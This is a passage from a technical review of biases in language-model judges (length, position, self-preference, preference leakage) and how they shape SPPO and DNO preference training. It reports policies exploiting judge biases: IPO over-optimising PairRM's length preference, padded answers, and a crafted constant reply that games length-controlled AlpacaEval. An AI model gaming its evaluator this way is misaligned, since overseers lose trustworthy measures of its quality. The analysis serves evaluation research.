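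Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 per cent), and GPT-4 failed on two. The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so random choice doesn't explain the failures. But the test is small, and a judge can pass it by detecting only the repetition. A judge that passes might still favour answers padded with unnecessary examples and caveats.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, varied length in a more ordinary way, by telling models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the answers with a fixed set of its own. When GPT-4 Turbo was also the model under test, its win rate was 22.9 per cent with the concise instruction and 64.3 per cent with the detailed one. The instructions change content as well as length,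 so some of the gap may reflect better answers.

The same difficulty affects a tournament in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which models argued before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Debaters got higher ratings with a 200-word limit than with a 100-word limit, and higher still with 300 words. The paper attributes this to a preference for longer arguments, even at the expense of truthfulness, but longer arguments also have room for more evidence.

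Newer judges still show verbosity bias. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that read both images and text compared an answer with a wordier one of the same meaning. The extra words affected their verdicts more than changing the order of the answers did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds, on a controlled set of 375 pairs, that verbosity bias varies between model families. A correction fitted to one company's judge may therefore fail on another's.

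The evidence on PairRM, SPPO's judge, is less direct. Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a rival training method, after three rounds of each. PairRM preferred the IPO policy, whose answers averaged 2,760 characters against SPPO's 2,163. When GPT-4-Turbo compared each policy's answers with its own, the IPO policy had a win rate of only 22 per cent and the SPPO policy 31 per cent. Wu and colleagues believe IPO exploited a length bias in PairRM. That is plausible, but the two policies probably differ in other ways too. The repetitive-list test would be an easy way to check PairRM for this bias.

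### Do people like length as much?

If people like long answers as much as a judge does, the judge is reproducing their preferences. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncontrolled because people had shown similar biases in the data the designers analysed. Later use of the leaderboard showed that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways they probably could not have exploited people's.

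*InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the judgements from MT-Bench, for which Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and 58 human experts judge answers to 80 two-part questions. Answer length correlated strongly with win rate for both GPT-4 and the experts. The correlation doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content, or show whether the experts gave length as much weight as GPT-4 did. A better comparison would show people the same padded pairs that the model judges saw.

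Human raters also disagree with one another, and length was the most common apparent cause in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. A judge with a fixed bias toward long answers will resolve these disagreements in favor of the same raters each time.

### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length from AlpacaEval by estimating what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, the predicted log-odds that the judge prefers m are

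(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ

The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψ values allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

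The length-controlled win rate leaves out the middle term, which accounts for length, and averages the predictions from the remaining terms over all 805 prompts. Suppose a model has a strength difference of −0.8, its longer answers add 0.4, and the last term is zero. The judge then prefers the model with log-odds of −0.4, or about 40 per cent of the time. Without the length term, it would prefer the model about 31 per cent of the time.

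The adjustment makes the benchmark much less sensitive to the instruction about length:

| Model | Raw win rate, from concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, from concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | from 22.9% to 64.3% | from 41.9% to 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | from 9.4% to 23.2% | from 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | from 9.2% to 24.4% | from 18.2% to 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | from 13.7% to 24.6% | from 23.0% to 23.2% |

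Correcting for length also brings the ranking of models closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real improvement is suggestive at best (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, it suggests that length affects GPT-4 Turbo's judgments more than those of Arena's voters. Dubois and colleagues call the votes a silver standard because internet users may also reward surface features.

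The regression treats any effect that comes through length as undesirable. It can therefore remove credit that a model deserves when the judge rightly prefers its longer answers to prompts that need a fuller explanation. It also assumes that one coefficient describes the effect of length on every prompt.

When a policy's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, the value of tanh is close to 1 on almost every prompt, so the regression can hardly distinguish the effect of length from the model's general strength. Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on φ to stop developers from gaming the adjustment by cutting off bad answers. In this case, the penalty would tend to credit the policy's advantage to strength, which stays in the adjusted score. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently re-implemented DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They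 caution that they did not validate the adjustment for the unusually long answers that some of their policies wrote.

Developers can still influence the adjusted score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a model to obey length limits, and changing only those limits varied its length-controlled win rate between 23 and 29 per cent. Tsai and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by a different Zheng and colleagues, in which a program that gave the same specially crafted reply to every prompt reached 86.5 per cent despite the length control.

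The adjustment applies only to evaluation. SPPO trains on PairRM's unadjusted outputs, and DNO relies on a rubric that rewards brevity.

### Position and what averaging removes

To test for position bias, a researcher shows a judge the same two answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues generated two answers to each MT-Bench question with GPT-3.5, so that the answers would be similar in quality, and counted how often the verdict survived the swap:

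| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining replies were in the wrong format. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2 per cent, which suggests that the model had partly been responding to the label "Assistant A". Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5 per cent, but Zheng and colleagues were unsure whether the examples introduced a bias of their own.

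They describe this as a hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. The figures therefore overstate the problem for answers that differ clearly in quality, but they may be about right for SPPO and DNO, whose answers mostly come from one policy. The newer judges in *MM-JudgeBias* varied widely in how robust they were to a change of order.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe position bias as relatively easy to address by rearranging the answers. The game needs this correction. Suppose a judge without position bias would prefer y to y′ with log-odds d, and that coming first adds b. When y comes first, it wins with probability σ(d + b). When y′ comes first, it wins with probability σ(−d + b). If b is positive, these probabilities add up to more than one, so always putting the answer being asked about first does not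 give a valid preference function.

Averaging over both orders gives y a probability of ½[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)], and the two answers' probabilities again add up to one. Neither answer benefits from its position, but the margin between them shrinks. With d = 1 and b = 2, an unbiased judge would prefer y 73 per cent of the time, but the averaged judge prefers it only 61 per cent of the time. With hard verdicts, the margin can disappear. Averaging the log-odds before converting them to a probability would recover d exactly if the effect of position is constant.

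Choosing the order at random takes only one query per pair. It removes position bias on average over many comparisons, but not from each individual verdict. Neither remedy affects bias toward longer answers or the judge's own style, because these biases favor the same answer in both orders.

DNO's rating step is harder to balance because six answers can appear in 720 orders. Tsai and colleagues always put the gold response last in their version, and they note that any position bias would therefore systematically raise or lower its score. Shuffling the answers for each prompt would at least spread the effect across all six.

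### Is a judge's own text simply better?

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing the win rates that LLM judges and people gave six models. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 per cent higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because they had so little data, they left the question open. They said a controlled test is difficult because researchers can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

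*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim, linking self-preference to a judge's ability to recognise its own text. Tsai and colleagues cite this paper and the one by Wataoka and colleagues as evidence that judges prefer outputs resembling their own. As in the original DNO, a policy answer needs a smaller lead to count as better than the gold response, but they say this is because GPT-4o rates its own text highly.

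A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues raise this possibility in the title of their 2025 paper, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Tsai and colleagues cite it when they acknowledge that scores alone cannot show whether GPT-4o's high ratings for its own text reflect bias or quality. The same objection applies to the average self-ratings in *MM-JudgeBias*. To separate bias from quality, an experiment needs another measure of quality, such as human votes, questions with known answers, or a different judge's ratings of the same answers.

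### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) base an experiment on the last of these options. They study a less obvious kind of favouritism, in which the judge did not write the answers but is related to the model that produced the training data. The trained model, which they call the student, may pick up features of that data, such as style and formatting, that the judge then rewards.

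Li and colleagues gave 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained a separate copy of the same student on each model's answers. They started from students that had received only general pre-training, to avoid traces of other chat models. Finally, the three large models judged the students against one another. One comparison, on AlpacaEval 2.0, came out as follows:

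| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Both judges evaluate the same answers, so a real difference in quality should affect both rows. The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average. GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95 per cent, and the rate GPT-4o gives it is 19.9 per cent above that. Gemini's student has an average of 54.05 per cent, and the rate Gemini gives it is 16.9 per cent above that. The score is the mean of these two relative excesses, 18.4 per cent, so it doesn't mean that bias added 18.4 percentage points to either win rate.

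Averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, the scores depended heavily on which models were involved:

| Judges, each paired with its own student | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
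| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The score cannot show which judge in a pair is more biased, so Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Relative to the majority vote, Gemini favoured its own student most, GPT-4o less and Llama least. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy, which would also explain why two of the pairs show almost no leakage.

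The judges seem to respond to this style without recognising its source. When Li and colleagues asked them to pick out their own students' answers, their accuracy was near or below chance. The answers did contain recognisable traces of the student that wrote them, since a small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

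In a further test, a different model rewrote the answers to remove particular features while keeping their meaning. With GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 as the judges, the score fell from 17.5 per cent to 9.0 per cent when the rewriting removed style, 9.8 per cent when it removed formatting and 11.2 per cent when it removed wording. This is close to the controlled test that Zheng and colleagues considered difficult, although rewriting by a single model may also make the answers more alike in other ways.

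For SPPO and DNO, an important question is how the judge's influence reached the student. Li and colleagues varied this for Mistral-7B, with the GPT and Gemini families as judges:

| Link between the judge and the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A closely related model in the judge's family wrote them | 8.9% |
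| A more distant model in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between the student's own answers | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

The fifth row is the closest to SPPO, in which the policy writes every answer and the judge only compares them. The smaller score suggests that a judge passes on much less of its preferences by choosing between answers than by writing them. But the experiment used one round of DPO with two answers per prompt, and the effect might be larger over several rounds.

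In DNO, GPT-4-Turbo influences the policy in both ways, a combination that Li and colleagues did not test. They found that leakage rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the judge, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as math problems, and stronger on subjective questions, where people are more likely to disagree.

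Li and colleagues also used human votes to check GPT-4 for bias. They took the pairs that GPT-4's side lost according to people and calculated the share in which the judge chose GPT-4's side anyway. They then subtracted the share of mistakes in the opposite direction. This measure, called error bias, was 17.8, and it fell to 7.3 when they corrected the verdicts using the bias measured on similar comparisons. Telling the judge in the prompt to be impartial did not reduce it (18.3).

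This measure does not fully answer the objection about quality, because human labels contain mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's side is better in 80 of 100 pairs and people mislabel a fifth of the pairs on each side. GPT-4's side then appears to lose 32 pairs but is actually better in 16 of them. A perfect judge would seem to err in GPT-4's favour in 50 per cent of those 32 pairs and against it in 6 per cent of the other 68, giving an error bias of 44. The measure is more convincing when the two sides are about equally good.

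Most of these figures come from judges released in 2023 and 2024. *MM-JudgeBias* finds that newer models still score their own outputs more favourably, but the amount of leakage could differ considerably in the frontier models of 2026, as it already did between Gemini and Llama.

### How a bias changes the payoff

A convenient way to describe length and self-preference biases in the game is as a bonus on the log-odds scale, which is also the scale of PairRM's output s:

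log [P(y ≻ y′) / P(y′ ≻ y)] = d(y, y′) + b(y) − b(y′)

Here d is the log-odds of the vote among raters, and b(y) is the amount the judge adds for some feature of y. Real biases may not be additive, but the formula shows where they matter.

Suppose that the longer of two answers gets a bonus of 0.4 and that raters are evenly split. The judge prefers the longer answer with probability σ(0.4), or 60 per cent. In the regularised game with τ = 0.1 and an even starting policy, the equilibrium then gives the longer answer 73 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens when more of the raters prefer the shorter answer:

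| Raters who prefer the shorter answer | Judge's probability for it | Policy's use of it, exact vote shares | Policy's use of it, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 27% |
| 60% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 70% | 61% | 88% | 75% |
| 90% | 86% | 98% | 97% |

The bonus hardly matters when nearly everyone agrees, but it cancels a 60 per cent majority. A moderate bias therefore has the most influence on questions that divide people, which are the ones the game was meant to handle better.

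SPPO's selection step can increase the effect. If the policy writes five equally good answers and one is longer, PairRM gives the longer one only a 60 per cent chance of beating each of the others. But SPPO keeps the answer with the highest average s, so the longer answer becomes the winner in the training data every time.

Self-preference works differently, because a bonus that applies equally to both answers cancels. If a judge adds 0.4 to everything the policy writes, then b(y) − b(y′) is zero for any two of its samples and the verdict doesn't change. The bonus affects the comparison when only one answer receives it, as in DNO when GPT-4-Turbo rates its own gold response beside the policy's answers.

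DNO selects training pairs by score thresholds, so a small bonus for the judge's own text can create a pair. Suppose an unbiased rater would score the gold response 4 and the policy's answer 3. DNO would not use this pair, because the gold score is too low and the gap too small. If the judge wrote the gold response and adds one point to it, the scores become 5 and 3, and DNO trains on the pair as a clear win for the gold response. The bonus can also hide a better answer from the policy. If that answer deserves 5 and the gold response 4, the extra point produces a tie, and DNO gets no training pair from the comparison.

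Removing the gold responses would not remove self-preference entirely, because some of the policy's answers will resemble the judge's writing more than others. If the bonus is proportional to resemblance and the judge's own text gets a bonus of 1, an answer with a resemblance of 0.7 gets a bonus 0.4 larger than one with a resemblance of 0.3. This difference equals the length bonus above and has the same effect on the equilibrium. The policy can then drift towards the judge's style even if no text written by the judge is used in training.

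Bonuses of this kind are scores, so they can also distort or destroy a majority cycle. In the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the unregularised equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If A is longer and gets a bonus of 0.4, the probabilities become 34 per cent for A, 15 per cent for B and 51 per cent for C. C gains most because A now beats B by more, while C still beats A. With a bonus of 0.8, the judge prefers A to both B and C, so the equilibrium always gives A.

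### When raters' biases cancel

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge reduces random error but not systematic bias. A judge that adds 0.4 for length does so on every pair, so its errors all push the policy toward longer responses.

Biases that differ between raters can partly cancel. If half the raters add 0.4 for the longer answer and half subtract 0.4, the vote between two otherwise equal answers is even. But when one answer is better, opposite biases shrink its majority, as averaging over two orders does. With d = 1 and biases of 2 and −2, the better answer's vote share falls from 73 to 61 per cent.

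Using many raters does not cancel a bias that most of them share. If half the raters add 0.8 for length and the other half add nothing, the longer answer gets 59.5 per cent of the vote, almost the same as under a judge that always adds 0.4. Judge models with similar training could also share a bias, in which case adding more of them would not remove it.

Whether raters' shared preference for longer answers needs correcting depends on the reason for it. Some people want more detail, and a vote share should include their preference. Others may take length as a sign of effort because they don't have time to read both answers, and might choose differently if they did. Careful instructions or checks of the content might reduce this second effect, but adding more raters of the same kind would not.

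## What happens to models trained against one judge

A policy trained against a single judge can win more comparisons because its answers are better, longer, or more suited to the evaluating model. The published SPPO experiments distinguish these explanations better than the DNO experiments do, because the DNO experiments used the same model as training judge and evaluator.

### SPPO under two judges

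Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct against PairRM for three rounds, then had GPT-4-Turbo compare the policy's answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0. They also trained policies with DPO and IPO, using the same judge and prompts.

| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 14.7% | 17.1% | 1,676 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 23.5% | 24.8% | 1,855 |
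| SPPO, round 2 | 27.6% | 26.9% | 2,019 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 31.0% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| DPO, round 1 | 20.4% | 23.8% | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.5% | 24.2% | 2,028 |
| DPO, round 3 | 23.4% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO, round 1 | 20.8% | 23.8% | 1,693 |
| IPO, round 2 | 23.4% | 21.1% | 2,660 |
| IPO, round 3 | 22.5% | 20.1% | 2,760 |

Models trained with SPPO improved in every round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9 to 38.8 per cent, while its answers became only 9 per cent longer, so length probably explains little of the gain. The gain also can't come only from features that PairRM alone rewards, because GPT-4-Turbo did the evaluation. The two models could still share a bias, such as one toward a certain format.

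PairRM ranked IPO's final policy above SPPO's, and each round's IPO policy above the previous one. But by GPT-4-Turbo's length-controlled measure, IPO got worse after the first round. A developer using only PairRM to evaluate the policies would have picked the one that GPT-4-Turbo ranked lowest of the three.

Wu and colleagues blame PairRM's length bias, but some of their other results complicate that explanation by showing that PairRM doesn't simply choose the longest answer. When PairRM picked the best of 16 answers from the original Mistral model, its picks averaged 1,529 characters, shorter than the model's ordinary answers. Different sampling settings might account for part of the difference, since Chen and colleagues measured 1,622 characters for the same model. PairRM's picks from Snorkel's DPO-trained model were also shorter than that model's ordinary answers, and its picks from the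 third SPPO policy were about the same length as that policy's ordinary answers.

The training loss also seems to matter. SPPO and IPO used the same judge, but IPO's answers were about 600 characters longer. When Wu and colleagues estimated each win rate from only the two answers kept for training, instead of all five, the final answers were shorter (1,961 characters) and the raw win rate fell to 28.2 per cent, but the length-controlled win rate was nearly the same (28.3 per cent). Estimating PairRM's preferences from all five answers therefore added little after adjusting for length.

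One of their printed examples shows what the extra length can contain. The prompt names the actors who played a soap opera character and asks who the character is. The original model lists the actors once, while the third-round policy lists them twice and adds that the character had "romantic relationships and business dealings", which the prompt doesn't mention. One example can't show how common such padding is, but the padding resembles the repetitive lists that fooled some of the early judges.

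### Did SPPO over-optimise PairRM?

A policy over-optimises a judge when further training keeps improving its results with that judge but makes its answers worse by a more reliable standard. Wu and colleagues claim that SPPO avoided this. Their evidence is that picking the best of 16 answers with PairRM still raised the length-controlled win rate after training:

| Policy | Ordinary answer | PairRM's pick of 16 | Gain in points |
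|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before training | 17.1% | 22.5% | 5.3 |
| Snorkel's DPO-trained model | 26.4% | 30.0% | 3.6 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.8% | 28.7% | 3.9 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.9% | 31.2% | 4.3 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.5% | 32.1% | 3.6 |

These gains show that PairRM and GPT-4-Turbo still partly agree on which of the policy's answers are better. If PairRM's remaining preferences were all for features that GPT-4-Turbo judged worse, PairRM's picks would have lowered the win rate.

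But the test compares answers from the same policy, and over-optimisation can change all of a policy's answers at once. Suppose training makes a policy end every answer with a paragraph of reassurance, which PairRM rates highly and readers find tiresome. All 16 answers contain the paragraph, so PairRM's choice depends on other differences between them and may well be the best answer. The win rate would then rise even though training had made every answer worse.

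There is also no example of a policy that fails the test. Snorkel's model gained as much as the third SPPO policy, although its answers averaged 2,736 characters. Wu and colleagues don't report a test result for the IPO policy, which they believe did exploit PairRM.

The round-by-round results are better evidence. PairRM preferred the newer policy in every round for all three methods. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the length-controlled win rate also rose each round for SPPO, but it fell in the last round for DPO and in the last two for IPO. On this benchmark, IPO therefore shows the pattern of over-optimisation, DPO shows a weaker form, and SPPO shows none within three rounds.

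Questions with known answers can be graded without relying on a judge's preferences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Mistral model got 41.9 per cent right. After three rounds of training, SPPO's policy got 42.7 per cent, IPO's 37.5 and DPO's 32.3. SPPO's average over six such benchmarks rose from the original model's 65.7 per cent to a peak of 66.8 in the second round, then fell to 66.4. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training on PairRM's preferences may not improve general performance and can even harm it.

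SPPO's results with Llama-3 are more mixed. Its scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench seem to have levelled off, though Chen and colleagues report a "severe performance collapse" on Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares answers to 500 difficult prompts. SPPO's score there went from 31.0 in the first round to 30.1 and then 29.8, a drop smaller than the standard error from sampling, which is about two points with 500 prompts. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, the score fell from 8.01 to 7.93. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by seven points over the same two rounds, so at least some of that improvement didn't carry over to other prompts and forms of judging.

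### Softening PairRM's verdicts

S-SPPO tests whether PairRM's confidence about nearly identical answers harms training. Besides pulling win rates towards one half for similar answers, Chen and colleagues add a penalty that pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the two answers in a pair. They compared the third-round policies with two GPT-4 annotators, the models that do the judging in AlpacaEval:

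| Policy | Length-controlled win rate, GPT-4 annotator | Length-controlled win rate, GPT-4 Turbo annotator |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, from Mistral | 28.5% | 34.9% |
| S-SPPO, from Mistral | 30.8% | 36.1% |
| SPPO, from Llama-3 | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| S-SPPO, from Llama-3 | 41.0% | 47.5% |

S-SPPO scored higher than SPPO in all four comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.7 points. Its answers were also somewhat longer, for example 2,287 characters against 2,066 for Llama-3 in the first column. Changing the annotator made a larger difference than changing the method, raising S-SPPO's scores by 5.3 points for Mistral and 6.5 for Llama-3. A difference of a few points between methods in separate papers could therefore come entirely from the evaluator.

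With Llama-3 and the GPT-4 Turbo annotator, correcting the win rates alone raised SPPO's score from 44.8 to 46.2 per cent, and the penalty on representations alone raised it to 45.2 per cent. If repeated runs confirm these small differences, PairRM's overconfidence about similar answers does some harm, but much less than the "critical instability" Chen and colleagues describe. Because PairRM is still the training judge, the experiment provides little evidence about its other biases.

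### DNO and GPT-4-Turbo

Rosset and colleagues, who used GPT-4-Turbo in both training and evaluation, ran three rounds on UltraFeedback and a larger experiment of six rounds with about ten times as many prompts:

| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5 before DNO | 7.0% | 10.8% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| UltraFeedback, round 3 | 25.0% | 22.6% | 2,228 | 7.48 |
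| Larger experiment, round 1 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 2,795 | 6.53 |
| Larger experiment, round 3 | 26.7% | 21.8% | 2,539 | 7.21 |
| Larger experiment, round 6 | 34.4% | 33.1% | 2,683 | 6.97 |

Their abstract reports the main result as a rise from 7 to 33 per cent, even after controlling for length, but this compares a raw starting win rate with a length-controlled final one. With length control at both points, the gain is 22 points, not 26. Chen and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that S-SPPO doubled Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 14.7 per cent, which is the model's raw win rate.

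Longer answers seem to explain why the raw win rate rose in the first round of the larger experiment, since the answers more than doubled in length and the length-controlled win rate fell. Length doesn't seem to explain the later gains, because between the third and sixth rounds the length-controlled win rate rose by 11 points while the answers grew by only 6 per cent.

Those later gains could reflect better answers or a closer match to GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, and the other benchmarks don't show which. MT-Bench scores fell between the third and sixth rounds. The final policy scored 6.97, below the 7.13 Orca-2.5 scored after two more passes of supervised training. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because MT-Bench has only 80 questions. In the UltraFeedback experiment, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5 to 54.2 per cent. The average over six benchmarks with known answers still rose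 from 65.2 to 67.5 per cent, helped by a large gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The policy's answers grew longer even though GPT-4-Turbo's rubric rewards concise ones. On the training prompts, they averaged 162 words before training, 671 after one round and 361 after two. Rosset and colleagues call the spike "wasted computation optimizing towards a spurious signal" and wish they had been able to control it better. They note that training with the DPO loss is known to produce longer answers.

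### An independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues rebuilt DNO from its published description and, in 2024, ran it on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o wrote the gold responses and rated all the answers. It also judged the final policies on AlpacaEval, comparing their answers with its own and with those of the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 | Average length in characters |
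|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 31.7% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| Llama, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| Llama, round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| Llama, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Mistral before training | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| Mistral, round 1 | 9.9% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| Mistral, round 2 | 13.6% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
| Mistral, round 3 | 18.4% | 38.2% | 7,506 |

The gains from DNO are therefore not specific to one starting model or one team's code. The trained Llama policy scored higher against both opponents than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Tsai and colleagues warn that this is a benchmark comparison and not a ranking of the two models, because the evaluator also supplied the smaller model's training signal.

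Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. In the third round, their length grew by another 40 per cent, and the policy did better against GPT-4o but slightly worse against GPT-4. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the gold responses may have pulled the policy towards GPT-4o's style, and that GPT-4o may judge such answers differently when comparing them with its own. They didn't test this, and the decline against GPT-4 is small enough to be noise.

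Some of the length may come from the evaluation. The second-round Mistral policy averaged 5,365 characters on AlpacaEval but only 2,951 on the training prompts. Both the prompts and the sampling differed. On AlpacaEval, the policy almost always chose the most probable next word, which can trap a small model in repetition until it reaches the length limit. Tsai and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of the final Llama policy's answers reached or came close to the limit. They didn't measure this for Mistral.

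GPT-4o scored its own fixed responses lower as training went on, just as GPT-4-Turbo had in the original experiments. In the Llama run, these scores averaged 4.86, 4.42 and 4.26 in successive rounds, while those for the policy's answers rose from 3.28 to 4.52, so by the third round GPT-4o was rating the policy's answers above its own. On AlpacaEval, the finished policy was nearly even with GPT-4o, winning 388 comparisons and losing 416. GPT-4o's scores for its own responses may have fallen because the prompts got harder or because it scored responses relative to one another, and Tsai and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Position bias may also have affected the scores, because GPT-4o's response always comes last in the rating query.

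### How much one run can show

Each result in the re-implementation comes from a single training run. Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of a raw win rate at no more than 1.9 points, but that accounts only for the choice of test prompts, so a second run could differ by more.

Results varied between the researchers' own training runs. For the tests in which they removed parts of the method, they trained another Llama policy with the full procedure in a separate configuration. Its raw win rate against GPT-4o was 41.8 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for the main run, and its answers averaged 5,324 characters instead of 3,786. The length-controlled win rates were closer, at 43.9 and 45.3 per cent. A third pipeline, with the same minimum gap in ratings but a cap on training steps, reached 37.7 per cent. The choice between two learning rates changed win rates against GPT-4 by 5 to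 10 points. If the researchers made that choice using the benchmark they report, the results are somewhat optimistic.

Their tests of the gold responses also depend heavily on the adjustment for length:

| Version of DNO | Win rate against GPT-4o | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 41.8% | 43.9% | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 40.9% | 37.0% | 2,648 |
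| Gold response always marked as the winner | 42.0% | 35.2% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o rated the gold response higher | 38.6% | 38.0% | 4,802 |

Removing the gold responses barely changed the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled win rate by seven points. The length adjustment is meant to remove the advantage of long answers, so it is surprising that it raised the score of the policy with the longest answers and lowered the score of the one with the shortest. One possible explanation is that a minority of extremely long answers lost their comparisons, which made the regression's estimated effect of length negative. Until someone validates the adjustment at these lengths, the seven-point drop is weak evidence that GPT-4o's text improves the policy.

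They also varied the minimum gap in ratings from one point to five. The number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 per cent. Since a small set of pairs with obvious differences in quality worked about as well, the benchmark gain probably doesn't depend on the judge's finer distinctions, which are where raters are most likely to disagree.

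### Changing the rater but not the evaluator

Tsai and colleagues repeated the experiments with downloadable models as raters. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated the Llama policy's answers, and Mistral Large rated the Mistral policy's. GPT-4o remained the evaluator. The Llama policy gained 8.4 points in length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o, 62 per cent of the 13.6 points it gained with GPT-4o as the rater. The Mistral policy gained 82 per cent as much as it did with GPT-4o as the rater.

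DNO evidently doesn't need GPT-4o's ratings to do well with GPT-4o as the evaluator. The missing 5.2 points in the Llama experiment are harder to interpret. GPT-4o may give more accurate ratings, or its ratings may teach the policy habits that GPT-4o later rewards. The two explanations predict different results with an unrelated evaluator. In the table, the first column contains the measured gains and the other two are hypothetical:

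| Rater during training | Gain according to GPT-4o | Gain according to an unrelated judge if GPT-4o's ratings are better | Gain according to an unrelated judge if GPT-4o favours its own student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Both explanations fit the first column, so changing only the rater can't distinguish them. Using an evaluator from outside the GPT family could, and Tsai and colleagues list this among the most important additions to their study. Adding GPT-4 as a second opponent doesn't solve the problem because GPT-4o is still the evaluator.

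The 62 per cent that remained may also reflect GPT-4o's influence. Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the gold responses in these runs, so GPT-4o may have supplied some of the training text. The 70B model and GPT-4o could also share biases. The percentages depend on the adjustment for length. By raw win rate against GPT-4o, about 94 per cent of the gain remained under the new raters for both policies.

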